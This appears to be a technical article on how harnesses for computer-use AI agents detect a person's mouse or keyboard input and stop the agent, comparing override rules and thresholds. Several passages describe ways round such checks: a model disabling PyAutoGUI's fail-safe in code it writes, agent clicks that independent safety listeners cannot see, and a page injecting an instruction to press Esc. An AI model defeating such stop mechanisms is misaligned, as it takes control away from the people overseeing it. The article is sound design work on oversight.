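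Browser developers are working on better ways to identify where input came from. In February 2026, WebKit, the engine behind Apple's Safari, gained a way to tell whether a mouse event came from hardware or automation (Robinson, 2026). Until web software can rely on this kind of information, an override for a browser agent should detect input in the operating system.

### Agents that work in the background

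Bonacci's open-source program, cua-driver, lets an agent operate Mac applications in the background, without using the person's pointer or keyboard focus. OpenAI had announced a similar feature for its coding agent Codex a few days earlier. Until then, Bonacci's company, Cua, had recommended running agents in isolated virtual machines to avoid conflict over the pointer and keyboard.

Bonacci first tried sending a click into the stream that the physical mouse uses. The click worked, but the window server moved the pointer to where the agent had clicked, as it would for a physical click. Delivering the click to a single process left the pointer alone, but Chrome ignored it. Bringing the target window to the front before clicking also worked, but took focus away from the user. Bonacci eventually used an undocumented part of macOS that delivers mouse events to one process and gets them past Chrome's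 filter. Keystrokes didn't need this workaround.

This routing simplifies one part of the override, which is telling the bookkeeper's input from the agent's. The agent's clicks no longer pass through the hardware stream, so a tap there receives her movements without the agent's mixed in, and the harness is less likely to mistake the agent's clicks for hers.

Other software has more trouble identifying where input came from. An independent safety program watching the shared input stream would detect none of the driver's clicks. The browser that receives them can't easily distinguish them from physical clicks either, because the driver has to make them acceptable to Chrome. Often the driver doesn't send a click at all. Its preferred method is to trigger a button through the accessibility interface, which lets programs such as screen readers operate applications without mouse events or coordinates.

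The separation is also incomplete, because Blender, Unity and many games accept clicks only from the shared stream. For these programs, cua-driver briefly brings the window to the front and moves the user's pointer. A listener that assumed every event in the stream was physical would then stop the agent because of its own click. Even a background agent therefore needs to track the events it sends.

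### A detection algorithm

The safest general method is to tag the agent's events, listen for input as close to the device as possible, and filter out the events the agent sent. The times in this sketch are only examples.

```
tag = a random number, new for each session
pending = empty list          # own events not yet received back
agent_may_act = false

start():
    post a harmless tagged event
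    if the listener receives it within 300 ms:
        agent_may_act = true

send(event):                  # the agent's only route to the desktop
    if not agent_may_act:
        discard event and return
    add tag to event
    add event and current time to pending
    post event

on_input(event):              # own thread; returns immediately
    if event has tag and matches an entry in pending:
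        remove that entry
    else if event comes from a device:
        report "physical" to the override rule
    else:
        report "other software" to the override rule

watchdog():                   # every 100 ms and before each action
    if the system reports that the listener is disabled
       or an entry in pending is older than 300 ms:
        agent_may_act = false
        discard queued actions
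        tell the user that the override has failed
```

The harness checks for both a tag and a matching entry in its list, so another program can't hide its events just by copying the tag. Where the platform doesn't allow tags, the harness can match events by type, position and time of arrival, though it will confuse some events that happen close together. On Windows, SendInput helps prevent this confusion because the system doesn't insert other input between events sent in one call.

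The watchdog guards against the Windows hook disappearing without notice. An application can't check directly whether its hook still exists, but each click by the agent should come back through the hook within a fraction of a second. If one doesn't, the harness stops. After a long gap between actions, the harness can send a harmless test event before it continues.

This only works if the agent's events pass the listener. On a Mac, the harness has to insert them at or before the point where its tap sits. Background clicks sent directly to one process won't reach the listener, and neither will XTEST events if the harness listens to the device files. In those cases, the harness needs a separate test event that takes the same route as physical input. Receiving synthetic events also doesn't prove that physical ones are arriving, since a Mac can block physical events during its suppression interval.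 To check physical input, a product could ask the user to move the mouse and press a key before the first task.

Stopping whenever the listener seems to have failed will sometimes stall the filing unnecessarily. For instance, Windows blocks synthetic input to programs with a higher integrity level and doesn't report that as the cause, so the missing click would trigger the watchdog even if the hook were working. A stalled task is still better than an agent that keeps going when nobody can stop it by touching the mouse. The check also has to cover every route the agent has to the desktop, including the accessibility actions that cua-driver prefers. docs.rs' *car-desktop 0.7.0*, the documentation of a library for desktop agents, describes a similar design in which one kill switch makes every input call fail.

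### Remote desktops, virtual machines and hardware agents

Suppose the bookkeeper connects to her office computer from home and sees the agent file an invoice in the wrong folder. She moves her mouse, which is attached to her home computer. If the office computer is a Mac, a tap at the hardware end could miss her movements, because Apple describes remote-control events as arriving later, at the point where input enters the login session. On Windows, a remote-control program that uses SendInput would give her movements the injected flag. If the harness counted only unflagged events as a person's, she couldn't stop the agent.

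Windows' remote-desktop service keeps a separate record of when each connection last received input, and a program with the right permission can read it, according to Microsoft's *RpcGetSessionProtocolLastInputTime*. A harness could use this record to detect that someone is active at the other end, but it would still have to check that the activity wasn't its own, since some agents also control their target over a remote connection. If the agent and the bookkeeper use the same remote-control server, that server is the best place to separate their input because it can identify which connection sent each event.

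In a virtual machine, where to listen for human input depends on where the harness runs. If it runs inside the virtual machine, its events carry the usual marks of synthetic input, while the person's normally arrive through an emulated mouse that looks like hardware. If the harness runs outside and drives the same emulated mouse, the system inside can't tell the two apart, so the listener has to run on the host computer, where the real mouse is connected. The listener should count only input that the person directs at the virtual machine's window. Otherwise, answering an email on the host would stop the agent.

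Input labelled as coming from hardware can still come from an agent. In *HIDAgent*, Bigham (2026) describes a device, built from three components costing less than $30, that lets an agent on one computer operate another. It captures the target's screen through a video cable and plugs into its USB port, where it appears as an ordinary mouse and keyboard. Nothing needs to be installed on the target, which is useful for phones and locked-down computers. Because the target receives the agent's clicks from a real device, an injected flag would not help identify them.

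Software listening for input on the target could still separate the two by device, if it could identify the agent's mouse. But installing it would give up the design's main advantage, and some targets, such as iPhones, restrict what other software can do. The bookkeeper could instead plug her mouse into the agent's computer, which would pass on her movements and log them as hers. A separate stop button on that computer would be simpler, but she would have to remember to use it.

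### Synthetic input from a real person

Synthetic clicks and keystrokes can express what a person wants as fully as input from a hand on the mouse. Some people operate a computer entirely through software, for example by dictating, looking at keys on an on-screen keyboard, or using a single switch to choose from a menu, and the assistive program sends the clicks and keystrokes. Microsoft's documentation for SendInput mentions accessibility applications among the function's users and describes how keyboard hooks should handle the Windows touch keyboard.

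If only hardware input could stop the agent, these users would have no override. Windows partly addresses this with a label that applications can check for each message. According to Microsoft's *INPUT_MESSAGE_ORIGIN_ID enumeration (winuser.h)*, the label's "hardware" value also covers input from programs with the UIAccess permission, which is meant mainly for assistive technology. The flag in a low-level hook marks input injected by any process. By these descriptions, the same press on an on-screen keyboard could be "injected" in a hook and "hardware" in an application. Input from an agent with UIAccess would also be labeled "hardware", so the label doesn't prove that a person was involved.

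The algorithm avoids part of this problem by subtracting the agent's events instead of selecting hardware events. Any remaining input could be a person's, and the override rule can specify how to handle input from other software. On a Mac, the harness could use the process ID to recognise a dictation program that the user has registered. On Windows, the hook doesn't identify the sender, so the harness may have to treat all other injected input as a possible attempt to stop the agent. That would cause false alarms when a password manager fills in a form, but the user can restart the agent. Ignoring the input could leave someone who depends on an on-screen keyboard with no way to stop it.

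Even this doesn't cover everyone. A voice-control program may press a button through the accessibility interface, as cua-driver does, without sending a mouse or keyboard event, so the listener detects nothing. People who use such software need a stop command that it can reach directly.

### Recognising people by timing and movement

If software has no record of where input came from, it can try to tell people from agents by how they move. Akamai, a web security company, has studied this on websites, which can't inspect their visitors' devices. The agent sessions it studied had sparse, direct mouse paths, often with gaps of two to three seconds between movements while the agent worked out its next step. The classifier sometimes labeled people as agents, typically visitors who opened a page, clicked one link and left. Akamai expects more training and timing data to reduce these errors.

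The same error would be serious in an override. A bookkeeper who sees a mistake may reach over, click "Cancel" once and wait, which is the kind of brisk behaviour that Akamai's model misclassified. The website can also collect data over a whole visit before classifying the visitor, while an override has to react to the first fraction of a second of movement.

Timing is also becoming a weaker clue. The gaps between an agent's inputs come from waiting for the model, so they shrink as models get faster, and they disappear within a batch action. Developers may also make an agent's input look more human without meaning to deceive anyone. The makc library can generate "natural" pointer paths and varied typing delays, and offers a slower setting for fragile interfaces. Bigham's device pauses for about a tenth of a second between commands because target devices mishandled commands that arrived faster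 than a person would send them. Someone with a tremor, a touchpad or an eye tracker moves the pointer differently from a typical mouse user, and a slow remote connection can distort anyone's timing.

A harness rarely needs to guess in this way, because it has a record of what it sent. Before each action, it can check whether the pointer is still where it last left it. If the pointer has moved, something else moved it. This check doesn't require a hook or a model of human movement, so it can catch some interventions after the main listener has failed. It misses keystrokes and pointer movements that the agent's next click overwrites. It also produces false alarms in programs that reposition the pointer themselves, as the games in Cornaby's account do.

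## Which physical input should count as an override

Once the harness detects that the bookkeeper has touched the mouse or keyboard, it needs a rule for whether to stop the agent. Developers have used four rules. The any-input rule stops the agent at every physical mouse movement or key press. The reserved-key rule stops it only when the bookkeeper presses one particular key or button. The window rule stops it only if the input goes to the window the agent is using. The waiting rule pauses the agent while the bookkeeper types and lets it resume once she has finished.

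Suppose the bookkeeper comes back at invoice seventeen, sees the wrong supplier's name in the form and reaches for the mouse. With the any-input rule, the harness stops the agent as soon as the pointer moves. With a reserved key, the agent keeps filing until she remembers the key and presses it. With the window rule, the agent keeps filing while she moves the pointer across her email, and stops when she clicks in the accounting program. The waiting rule applies only to typing, so moving the mouse doesn't stop the agent. If she starts typing a correction, the agent waits until she pauses and then fills in the next field.

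The ranking changes if she only wants to answer an email while the agent works. The any-input rule stops the filing unnecessarily, while the other three let it continue, though the waiting rule causes short delays. The best rule therefore depends largely on what she and the agent share.

### When the agent uses the person's pointer

When an agent works in the foreground, any touch of the mouse can disrupt its work, even if the person didn't mean to take control. This is a good reason for the harness to pause on any input.

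Chrome Remote Desktop, which lets someone operate a computer from elsewhere while another person may be sitting at it, has a similar rule. Its open-source file *remote_input_filter.cc*, part of Chromium, makes the computer ignore remote input if the local mouse moved recently, so the person at the machine gets priority without having to press anything. In an older version of the file, remote input is ignored for two seconds after the mouse moves.

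A two-second pause is reasonable when a human is controlling the pointer remotely, since she can see that it isn't responding and look at the screen again. An agent that resumed after two seconds might click based on a screenshot taken before the interruption, so it needs at least a new screenshot, and often permission from the person who interrupted.

OpenWork's *Work in desktop apps* (8 September 2026 version) describes a Mac agent that asks for this permission. In its mouse-and-keyboard mode, the agent operates one approved window while that window is in front. Any user input or switch to another program pauses the session, and only the user can resume it, by clicking a button in a floating panel.

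Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, instead reserves the Esc key for stopping it. According to Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer from the CLI*, as of 23 October 2026, the Mac version hides the user's other programs while Claude works and shows a notification that pressing Esc will stop Claude. Pressing Esc in any program aborts the current action, brings back the hidden programs and returns control to the user. Pressing Ctrl+C in the terminal where Claude Code is running does the same.

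Claude Code also consumes the key press, so no other program receives it. Anthropic does this to guard against prompt injection, in which text on the screen contains instructions meant for the model. A malicious page could presumably include an instruction to press Esc to close a warning. Consuming the key press can also keep the bookkeeper from losing a half-finished entry when she stops the agent, because Esc closes the current form in many programs.

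Anthropic doesn't specify whether moving the mouse stops Claude Code, so a user shouldn't count on it. On 20 September 2026, Anthropic's guide to the desktop version listed Esc as the shortcut for stopping Claude's response, but only within the app's Code tab, and gave no stop key that works from other programs. The two versions share the same computer-use engine, so Esc may well work everywhere in both. According to Anthropic, the desktop app also has a stop button that interrupts Claude immediately, whereas Claude reads a typed correction only after the current action finishes.

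A clear override rule matters most for Codex on Windows, because the agent always works in the foreground there. The Tech Outlook's *OpenAI rolls out Windows support for Codex's Computer Use* (30 May 2026) repeats OpenAI's warning that Codex will move the pointer, type and take over the foreground. *Codex Computer Use on Windows* (2026) suggests following the task from a phone or running Codex in a virtual machine. Both keep the user away from the agent's mouse, but neither covers a user who returns to the desk and grabs that mouse.

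OpenAI's user documentation doesn't make clear whether moving the mouse stops the agent on Windows. Its instructions for the Mac version, dated 26 May 2026, say that users can "stop the task or take over your computer at any time", but don't explain how. In July, the Codex app became part of a new ChatGPT desktop app, according to OpenAI's *Moving to the new ChatGPT desktop app*. *Using your computer and browser*, OpenAI's 29 August walkthrough of the new app, covers installation and permissions but not stopping.

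### A reserved corner of the screen

A mouse movement can also serve as a reserved signal. PyAutoGUI, a popular Python library for controlling the mouse and keyboard, has a fail-safe that stops a script if the pointer is in a corner of the screen when the script next calls the library. People rarely push the pointer into a corner by accident, and in a panic it is easier to shove the mouse than to find a key. The script keeps running until that call, so the pointer has to stay in the corner, and the fail-safe doesn't check whether a person moved it there.

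On 27 November 2026, OpenAI recommended that GPT-6 Astra write short programs to operate the computer, and OpenAI's current developer guide uses PyAutoGUI in its sample code for desktops. The sample's tool description, which the model reads, includes an instruction to keep the fail-safe enabled.

The model can bypass the fail-safe because it writes the code that the fail-safe is supposed to stop. One line of Python turns the fail-safe off, and a script can also catch the error it raises and continue. The fail-safe therefore depends partly on the model following an instruction, so it isn't a hard interrupt. A developer could fix this by checking the pointer in a separate process that the model's code can't change. OpenAI also advises developers to support cancellation, which gives the user another way to stop the agent if the fail-safe doesn't work.

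### When the agent works in the background

The any-input rule would defeat the purpose of background mode, since the agent would stop whenever its user did any work.

Claude gained a background mode on the Mac in September 2026 (Gangwar, 2026, *Here's how both Claude and you can use the same computer simultaneously*). The mode is available in Claude Code's desktop app and in Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office tasks. Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer in Cowork*, in the version of 9 November 2026, says that Claude leaves the pointer and keyboard alone and "generally waits if you're in the middle of typing". Anthropic doesn't define "generally" or say how much time without input must pass before Claude acts again.

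Waiting protects the user's typing, but it isn't an override. If the bookkeeper is typing to undo the agent's mistake, the agent will continue once she stops typing to think. Anthropic also says users can stop Claude at any point, but it doesn't name a key for this or mention mouse movement.

Some tasks require Claude to leave background mode and use the full screen, and Claude asks for permission the first time this happens in a session. Users can also choose a "Full control" setting, which makes Claude take over the screen while it works. In both cases the agent works in the foreground, where waiting for the user to stop typing is no longer enough. The rule for what counts as an override should change when the agent moves to the foreground.

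OpenWork's September documentation describes a product that switched rules in this way. Besides the mouse-and-keyboard mode, it had a mode in which the agent worked through a program's accessibility controls and left the pointer free. In that mode, the agent paused only for input in the program it was using. The bookkeeper could have written emails without interrupting the filing, but a click in the accounting program would have paused it.

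By 30 November, OpenWork had simplified the controls to three buttons. "Take over" pauses the agent's input, "Continue" gives control back to the agent and "Stop" ends the task. OpenWork doesn't state on the newer page whether moving the mouse or typing also pauses the agent. It may have removed the automatic pause or only the description of it, so a user who relied on that pause would need to test it again.

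Hermes Agent, from the AI company Nous Research, uses Bonacci's cua-driver to work in the background on macOS, Windows and Linux. According to Nous Research's documentation dated 5 November 2026, the user approves background and foreground actions separately, so permission for a background click never covers a click that brings a window forward. The documentation does not describe any way for the user to stop the agent with mouse or keyboard input.

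Hermes Agent instead relies on the model to avoid interrupting the user. Its *Computer Use* skill, as of December 2026, instructs the model not to grab the focus and to use the foreground only when the user isn't actively working. But the model may have little evidence of whether the user is working, because the skill also instructs it to take screenshots of one program at a time. A screenshot of the accounting program doesn't show that the bookkeeper is writing an email. The harness could check for recent physical input before each foreground action, so that the model wouldn't have to judge this itself.

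### Collisions over documents, the clipboard and focus

A background agent has its own way of clicking but shares the computer's files, clipboard and screen with the user. This sharing causes conflicts, which the four rules handle differently.

Suppose the agent is entering payments in a spreadsheet, and the bookkeeper opens the same spreadsheet to add a missing supplier. The window rule works well here, because her first click in the spreadsheet pauses the agent. The waiting rule fails because the agent holds back only while she inserts a row and types the supplier's name. It then enters the next payment where the right row used to be, and each later payment also ends up one row off. With only a reserved key, she and the agent edit the spreadsheet at the same time until she notices.

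The window rule fails if the user edits the spreadsheet in her browser while the agent has it open in Excel, because none of her input goes to the agent's window. To catch this, the harness has to check for changes to the document as well as for input. OpenWork's September version had a partial safeguard. If the window no longer matched the agent's last observation, the agent had to look again before sending input. That would catch a new row only if it was visible in the window. OpenAI advises people using Codex on the Mac to avoid the overlap by asking Codex to use a different browser from their own.

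The clipboard is harder to protect because the agent and the bookkeeper can interfere with each other even when they're using different programs. The agent copies an invoice number, the bookkeeper copies a client's address in her email, and the agent then pastes the address into the accounting form. The reverse can also happen, and she might paste a supplier's bank details into a message to a client. The window rule ignores her keystroke because it went to the email program. The waiting rule delays the agent's paste but doesn't correct it. The any-input rule would stop the agent in time, but it would also stop the agent whenever she typed.

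The better remedy is to keep the agent away from the shared clipboard. It can type the invoice number or set the field's value directly. If it has to paste, the harness can first use the change counter in Windows or macOS to check whether the clipboard has changed since the agent copied to it. Claude Code lists clipboard access as an extra permission when it asks to use a program, so the user can see the risk before approving the request.

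A dialog that takes keyboard focus can do harm before the user can react. Suppose a bookkeeper is typing an email when the agent's work opens a dialog in front of it to confirm deleting a duplicate invoice. She presses Enter to start a new paragraph and confirms the deletion instead. Cua, the company behind cua-driver, warns that launching a program can bring its window to the front even in background mode.

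Under the window rule, her Enter keypress would count as an override because it went to a window belonging to the agent's program. She didn't mean to take control, but the agent should still pause because it has just disrupted her work. The pause comes too late to save the invoice. The waiting rule is more useful here because it can prevent the collision. If the harness holds back any action that might open a window until she has stopped typing, the dialog is less likely to appear while she is in the middle of a sentence. It may still do so if a slow program opens it several seconds after the agent's click.

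Many people press Esc to dismiss an unexpected dialog. If the harness reserves Esc for stopping the agent and doesn't pass the key press on, the agent stops but the dialog stays open, and the user's next Enter could still confirm it. The harness should therefore show clearly that it used the key press to stop the agent.

### When the computer is locked

Codex on the Mac can also work while the screen is locked, if the user has enabled this. According to OpenAI's instructions of 26 May 2026, the user starts a task from another device, such as a phone. When the task needs a program on the Mac, Codex temporarily unlocks the computer, covers every display and blocks local use. If Codex detects input from the local keyboard or pointer, it locks the Mac again and won't unlock it automatically until the user has unlocked it by hand.

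This is an any-input rule, but it serves a different purpose from an ordinary override. The owner has locked her computer and left, so whoever touches the mouse may be a stranger. Handing over control, which is the right response at an open desktop, would give that stranger access to the firm's accounts. Locking the screen makes the person prove their identity before getting access.

The rule also makes sense because the only reason to use the mouse while the computer is locked is to unlock it. A cleaner who bumps the desk can still stall the filing until the owner returns to unlock the Mac in person. That is a nuisance, but an unlocked computer with a stranger at the keyboard would be much worse. OpenAI doesn't specify whether relocking cancels the task or only suspends it.

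### When the agent has its own desktop

Some agents work on a separate virtual desktop, which the user watches in a window. Only input directed at that window should count as an override, as with a virtual machine.

Products that give the agent its own desktop usually provide a button for taking control. Bytebot's *Takeover Mode* (version of 18 June 2026) tells users to open the task, click the takeover button, do what is needed on the agent's desktop and then release control. Bytebot also switches to takeover mode automatically when the agent reports that it needs help. If the user leaves the task's page without releasing control, the task stays stuck in takeover mode. Hermes Agent can give an agent its own desktop on a server, called Bot Screen, where the user can take over to log in or enter a security code. OpenAI's booking demo for developers lets the user take control, return it or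 stop.

A button suits this arrangement because it is next to the picture of the agent's desktop, where anyone who notices a mistake is already looking. It also separates taking over from looking around, since people click on a streamed picture to scroll it or bring its window forward. But the button adds a step in an emergency. A product could reduce this problem by pausing the agent when the user first clicks in the picture, then asking whether she wants control.

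A separate desktop keeps the agent and the bookkeeper from competing for the mouse, but the agent's actions can still have effects outside that desktop. If the accounting program runs online, a payment the agent submits from a virtual desktop is as real as one submitted from the bookkeeper's own computer, so she needs to be able to stop it just as quickly.

### A reserved key or any input

The main argument for a reserved key is that pressing it shows intent. The bookkeeper may move the mouse for many reasons, but if a notification has told her that Esc stops the agent and she presses Esc, she almost certainly wants it to stop. The harness can then stop the agent at once without asking whether she meant it. The same key can also work in the foreground, in the background and from any program.

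The difficulty with Esc is that the user has to remember it. If people in an emergency can do only what they have rehearsed, as Shneiderman argued, a user who sees a wrong payment may not think of a key she has never used. Claude Code helps by showing a notification the first time Claude uses the computer in each turn, but a user who was out of the room may have missed it. A colleague who passes the desk and sees something going wrong may not know that an agent is running. A permanent label on the screen, such as "Agent working, Esc to stop", would help them both.

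Esc is easy to find, and it is a reasonable stop key while Claude Code has hidden the user's other programs. In background mode, it would cause many false alarms because people often press Esc to close menus or leave full-screen video. A background agent needs a rarer key combination, although that is harder to remember. The agent's own key presses can also interfere with the stop key. If the agent is holding down Ctrl on Windows when the user presses Esc, the system receives Ctrl+Esc, which normally opens the Start menu. The listener should therefore accept the stop key whatever other keys are down.

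The any-input rule avoids these problems because the user has nothing to learn. Someone who has never heard of the agent can stop it by taking the mouse, which she would do anyway. But the rule also stops the agent when she didn't mean to. This objection is fairly weak when she and the agent share a pointer, since an accidental nudge can spoil the agent's click and a pause may be useful anyway. It is decisive when the agent works in the background, because most of her mouse use then has nothing to do with the agent.

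### A combined rule

The two rules work well together if they have different consequences. Chrome Remote Desktop detects keyboard shortcuts as well as mouse and touch movements (Chromium, 2012), and the local side can either pause remote input temporarily or disconnect the session (Chromium, 2013). An agent's harness could likewise pause in response to ordinary input and stop completely when the user presses a reserved key.

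The reserved key would work the same way in every arrangement where the person has access to the desktop. The effect of ordinary input would depend on what she and the agent share:

| Arrangement | What ordinary input should do | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Foreground | Any mouse or keyboard input pauses the agent | A bumped desk interrupts the task |
| Background | Input in the agent's program pauses it; typing elsewhere delays actions that could take the focus | The agent misses edits to the same document from another program |
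| Locked computer | Any input locks the screen again | A passer-by stalls the task until the owner returns |
| Separate desktop | A click in the agent's desktop pauses it; other input has no effect | A click meant only to scroll the picture interrupts the task |

When a background agent briefly needs the foreground, the harness should apply the foreground rule until it returns focus. The harness can do this because it carries out the switch. In cua-driver, for example, each action has a background or foreground setting, according to Cua's documentation from 5 November 2026.

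This combination is better than any of the four rules alone, but it has a serious drawback: the rule changes with the arrangement, so a habit learned in one can cause a miss in another. A bookkeeper who has learned that moving the mouse stops the agent will try the same thing when it is working in the background. The pointer will move over her own email, and the agent will keep working.

Using one rule everywhere would avoid the confusion, but the only rule that makes sense in every arrangement is a reserved stop key, which people are more likely to forget than any other rule. It would be better to show users which rule applies. While the agent works in the background, a small panel could stay on the screen with a stop button and the name of the stop key. A user who has already grabbed the mouse could then click the button.

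## Setting the threshold between false alarms and misses

Even an override meant to respond to any mouse movement needs a minimum distance, because a mouse can report movement when nobody is touching it. Heskett (2007), in *mouse moves one pixel, screen re-enabled*, described a wireless mouse that moved about one pixel every 30 to 45 seconds while lying on the desk. A harness that reacted to each of those movements would interrupt the agent 80 to 120 times an hour. But a harness that reacts only to large movements will sometimes miss a person's attempt to stop the agent.

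Deciding when the agent should yield is a detection problem, like deciding how much smoke should set off a fire alarm. The two correct outcomes are a hit, in which the agent yields to a person who wants control, and a correct rejection, in which it ignores an accidental movement.

### The trade-off curve

Suppose a developer records 1,200 mouse movements while the agent works, and asks the bookkeeper after each one whether she meant to take control. These are made-up numbers:

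| Distance in the first second | Typical cause | Movements | Meant to take control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10 pixels | A two-pixel drift | 1,000 | 1 (0.1%) |
| 10 to 50 pixels | A bumped desk | 100 | 5 (5%) |
| Over 50 pixels | A deliberate grab | 100 | 98 (98%) |

If the harness stops the agent at every movement, it catches all 104 attempts to take control and causes 1,096 false alarms. With a minimum of 10 pixels, it misses one attempt and causes 97 false alarms. With a minimum of 50 pixels, it misses six attempts and causes two false alarms.

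A receiver operating characteristic curve shows the trade-off between misses and false alarms by plotting the share of attempts to take control that the harness catches against the share of accidental movements that stop the agent. Changing the minimum distance only moves the harness along this curve. Reducing both kinds of error at once requires better information, such as whether the person also pressed a button.

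### The threshold formula

The best point on the curve depends on how much harm each error does. Let p be the probability that the person wants control, given the input the harness has detected. Let C_FA be the harm from a false alarm and C_miss the harm from a miss.

If the harness stops the agent, it makes a mistake with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FA. If it lets the agent carry on, the expected cost is p × C_miss. Stopping is better when p × C_miss is greater than (1 − p) × C_FA. Adding p × C_FA to both sides and dividing by the sum of the two costs gives the rule:

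**Yield when p > C_FA / (C_FA + C_miss)**

The threshold depends only on how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm. If a miss is nine times as bad, the agent should yield whenever there is more than a 10 percent chance that the person wants control.

Horvitz used the same reasoning for LookOut, his email assistant. He gave each of the four outcomes a utility between zero and one, then found the probability, p*, at which acting and not acting have equal expected utility. This p* equals the threshold above if C_FA is the utility lost by acting when the user doesn't want the system to act, and C_miss is the utility lost by not acting when she does. Acting meant opening a calendar in LookOut, but for an override it means stopping the agent.

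Horvitz also let users set LookOut's thresholds directly, and pointed out that any such setting implies a judgment about how bad each kind of error is. A developer who makes the agent yield only when p is above 50 percent assumes that a miss is no worse than a false alarm, which is hard to defend for an agent that can make payments.

At least one research system cancels an agent's actions based on a probability, though it responds to changes on the screen rather than to human input. *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* (2026) describes NightWatch, a program that monitors the screen while the agent's model works out its next step. In a colour-matching game, the swatches moved during the 5.8 seconds the model took to produce a click. NightWatch estimated a 97 percent probability of a problem with the target and discarded the click, which would have hit the wrong colour.

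### A scroll and a payment

Suppose the bookkeeper needs two minutes after a false alarm to notice that the agent has stopped and restart it. If the agent is scrolling through a list of suppliers, she needs only half a minute after a miss to reach for the mouse again and scroll back. The threshold is then 2 / (2 + 0.5), or 80 percent. The deliberate grab is above it, so the harness should yield to the grab and ignore the bumped desk and the drift.

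Now the agent is about to click "Pay" on an invoice with the wrong bank details. If the harness misses her input, she will spend two hours on the phone recovering the money, so the threshold falls to 2 / (2 + 120), or about 1.6 percent. The harness should now stop for the bumped desk as well, because stopping for a bump loses her 1.9 minutes on average, compared with six for carrying on. The drift, at 0.1 percent, is still below the threshold.

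Applying these costs to all 1,200 movements shows how the best minimum distance changes:

| Minimum distance | Misses | False alarms | Total cost during scrolls | Total cost before payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1,096 | 2,192 minutes | 2,192 minutes |
| 10 pixels | 1 | 97 | 194.5 minutes | 314 minutes |
| 50 pixels | 6 | 2 | 7 minutes | 724 minutes |

The threshold should be lower when the pending action is harder to undo, because a miss does more harm while a false alarm does about the same. With these numbers, even a two-pixel drift would justify stopping the agent if a miss were worse than losing about 33 hours of work. A large transfer that the bank can't recall could easily be that harmful.

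To apply this rule, the harness has to identify what the agent is about to do. The model may return only click coordinates, with no indication that the click will submit a payment. The harness can often look up the button's name through the accessibility interface. It could also prompt the model to label each action as reversible or not, but a model that has misread the page may get the label wrong too. When it's unclear whether an action can be undone, the harness should treat it as hard to undo, even though this will cause some unnecessary stops.

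The harness should also keep a record of input it has just ignored. If someone bumps the desk during a scroll and the agent's next action, a second later, is a payment, the harness should check the bump again against the payment's lower threshold.

The probability also changes with the situation. Users in CowCorpus stepped in at about 15 percent of steps, but they were watching the agent. If the bookkeeper has gone to lunch, a 30-pixel movement is more likely to come from a passing colleague bumping the mouse than from someone who wants control. If she has just brought the accounting program to the front and scrolled to invoice seventeen, the same movement is probably stronger evidence that she wants control.

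### Distance, duration and type of input

Screen savers also have to ignore accidental movement, so they provide some tested distance thresholds. XScreenSaver, a screen saver for Linux and similar systems, ignores the mouse if it moves less than 10 pixels in a second, so that bumping the desk doesn't wake the screen. Aaltonen (2006) forwarded a bug report that passing trams and footsteps interrupted GNOME's screen saver. A developer replied that it already ignored movements of less than 50 pixels and that he didn't understand how walking past could stop it. *Better screensaver or DPMS for discard tiny mouse motion* (Fraga, 2008) quotes troubleshooting advice that lists "Cats, trucks, doors, and earthquakes" as likely causes of a bumped mouse.

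These values are only a starting point for an override, because when a screen saver misses a movement, the user just has to move the mouse again. Pixels also measure hand movement imprecisely. The same push moves the pointer further at a higher pointer speed, so the harness should adjust the minimum to each user's settings.

A minimum distance has to be measured within a time window. Heskett's mouse would take at least five minutes to travel 10 pixels. A harness that measures movement over one second would therefore ignore it, but one that adds up all movement since the task began would eventually stop the agent. Duration also helps distinguish a bump, which ends quickly, from a grab, in which the pointer keeps moving. But the harness has to wait to tell them apart, and the agent may click in the meantime.

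For the keyboard, the number and type of key presses matter more. libinput, a Linux input-device library, briefly disables the touchpad while someone types so that their palm doesn't move the pointer. The timeout is longer after several key presses than after one. An override could likewise treat a single letter as a possible accident and a whole word as typing.

libinput also ignores some presses of modifier keys such as Ctrl and Shift, because people hold them down while clicking. An override shouldn't copy this exemption without changes. If the bookkeeper is holding Shift when the agent clicks a file, the agent may select a whole row of files instead. The harness should hold back the click until she releases the key, even if it doesn't treat the key press as a request to stop.

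A harness can combine these signs into one estimate of p. A 20-pixel movement followed by a click is much stronger evidence than the movement alone. The settings need to be adjustable for people who have tremors or use eye trackers.

### Quiet periods

A simple way to limit the disruption from a false alarm is to let the agent resume automatically after a period without physical input. A component of *axmcp* (2026), an open-source toolkit for controlling Mac programs, does this.

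The component's documentation, *intervention* (2026), describes a monitor with two settings, which control whether it is on and how long the quiet period lasts. When it starts, the monitor installs a listen-only event tap, which can observe input but can't block it, so the person's mouse and keyboard keep working normally. It records the time and type of the latest physical input. A function called "Blocked" reports whether the agent's actions should pause. The monitor's status omits the content of the input, so a program reading it can tell that someone typed but not what they typed.

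The basic rule is to block the agent until one quiet period has passed since the last physical input, so each new movement or key press restarts the wait.

The documentation doesn't recommend a length for the quiet period or mention a minimum distance. If a monitor of this kind counted every one-pixel movement, a five-second quiet period would block the agent 11 to 17 percent of the time on a computer with Heskett's mouse, and with a one-minute quiet period the agent would never act. A quiet period therefore works better with a minimum distance. The monitor may have since changed, because the component appears in version 0.2.0 of axmcp, from April 2026, but not in the latest version.

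Choosing the length of the quiet period involves the same trade-off as choosing the distance. If the period is too short, the bookkeeper stops moving the mouse to read an invoice number and the agent takes the pointer from her. This is a miss, even though the harness detected her input. If the period is too long, the agent sits idle after every nudge. But a false alarm now delays the agent by a few seconds, instead of the two minutes it takes to restart it by hand, so the harness can react to weaker signs of human input.

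The length of the wait can vary. Following libinput's example, a harness could wait two seconds after a nudge and 20 after a typed sentence. LookOut similarly waited longer for an answer to its offers of help when it inferred that the user probably wanted the service. Users may also need to adjust the wait. libinput made its typing timeout adjustable in version 1.31.0, according to UbuntuHandbook's *Libinput 1.31.0 added Adjustable Disable While Typing Timeout* (2026).

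Two other features of libinput would suit an override. A touch that starts while someone is typing never moves the pointer, even after the typing stops. Similarly, the harness should discard any action that the agent chose before or during the user's input. Physical touchpad buttons keep working while libinput has disabled the rest of the touchpad, and a reserved stop key should likewise work during a quiet period.

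### Pausing first and cancelling later

The harness can also respond in two stages. At the first sign of physical input, it holds the agent's next action for a few seconds but keeps the plan. If the person keeps moving the mouse, clicks, or presses a stop button, the harness cancels the plan. Otherwise the agent continues.

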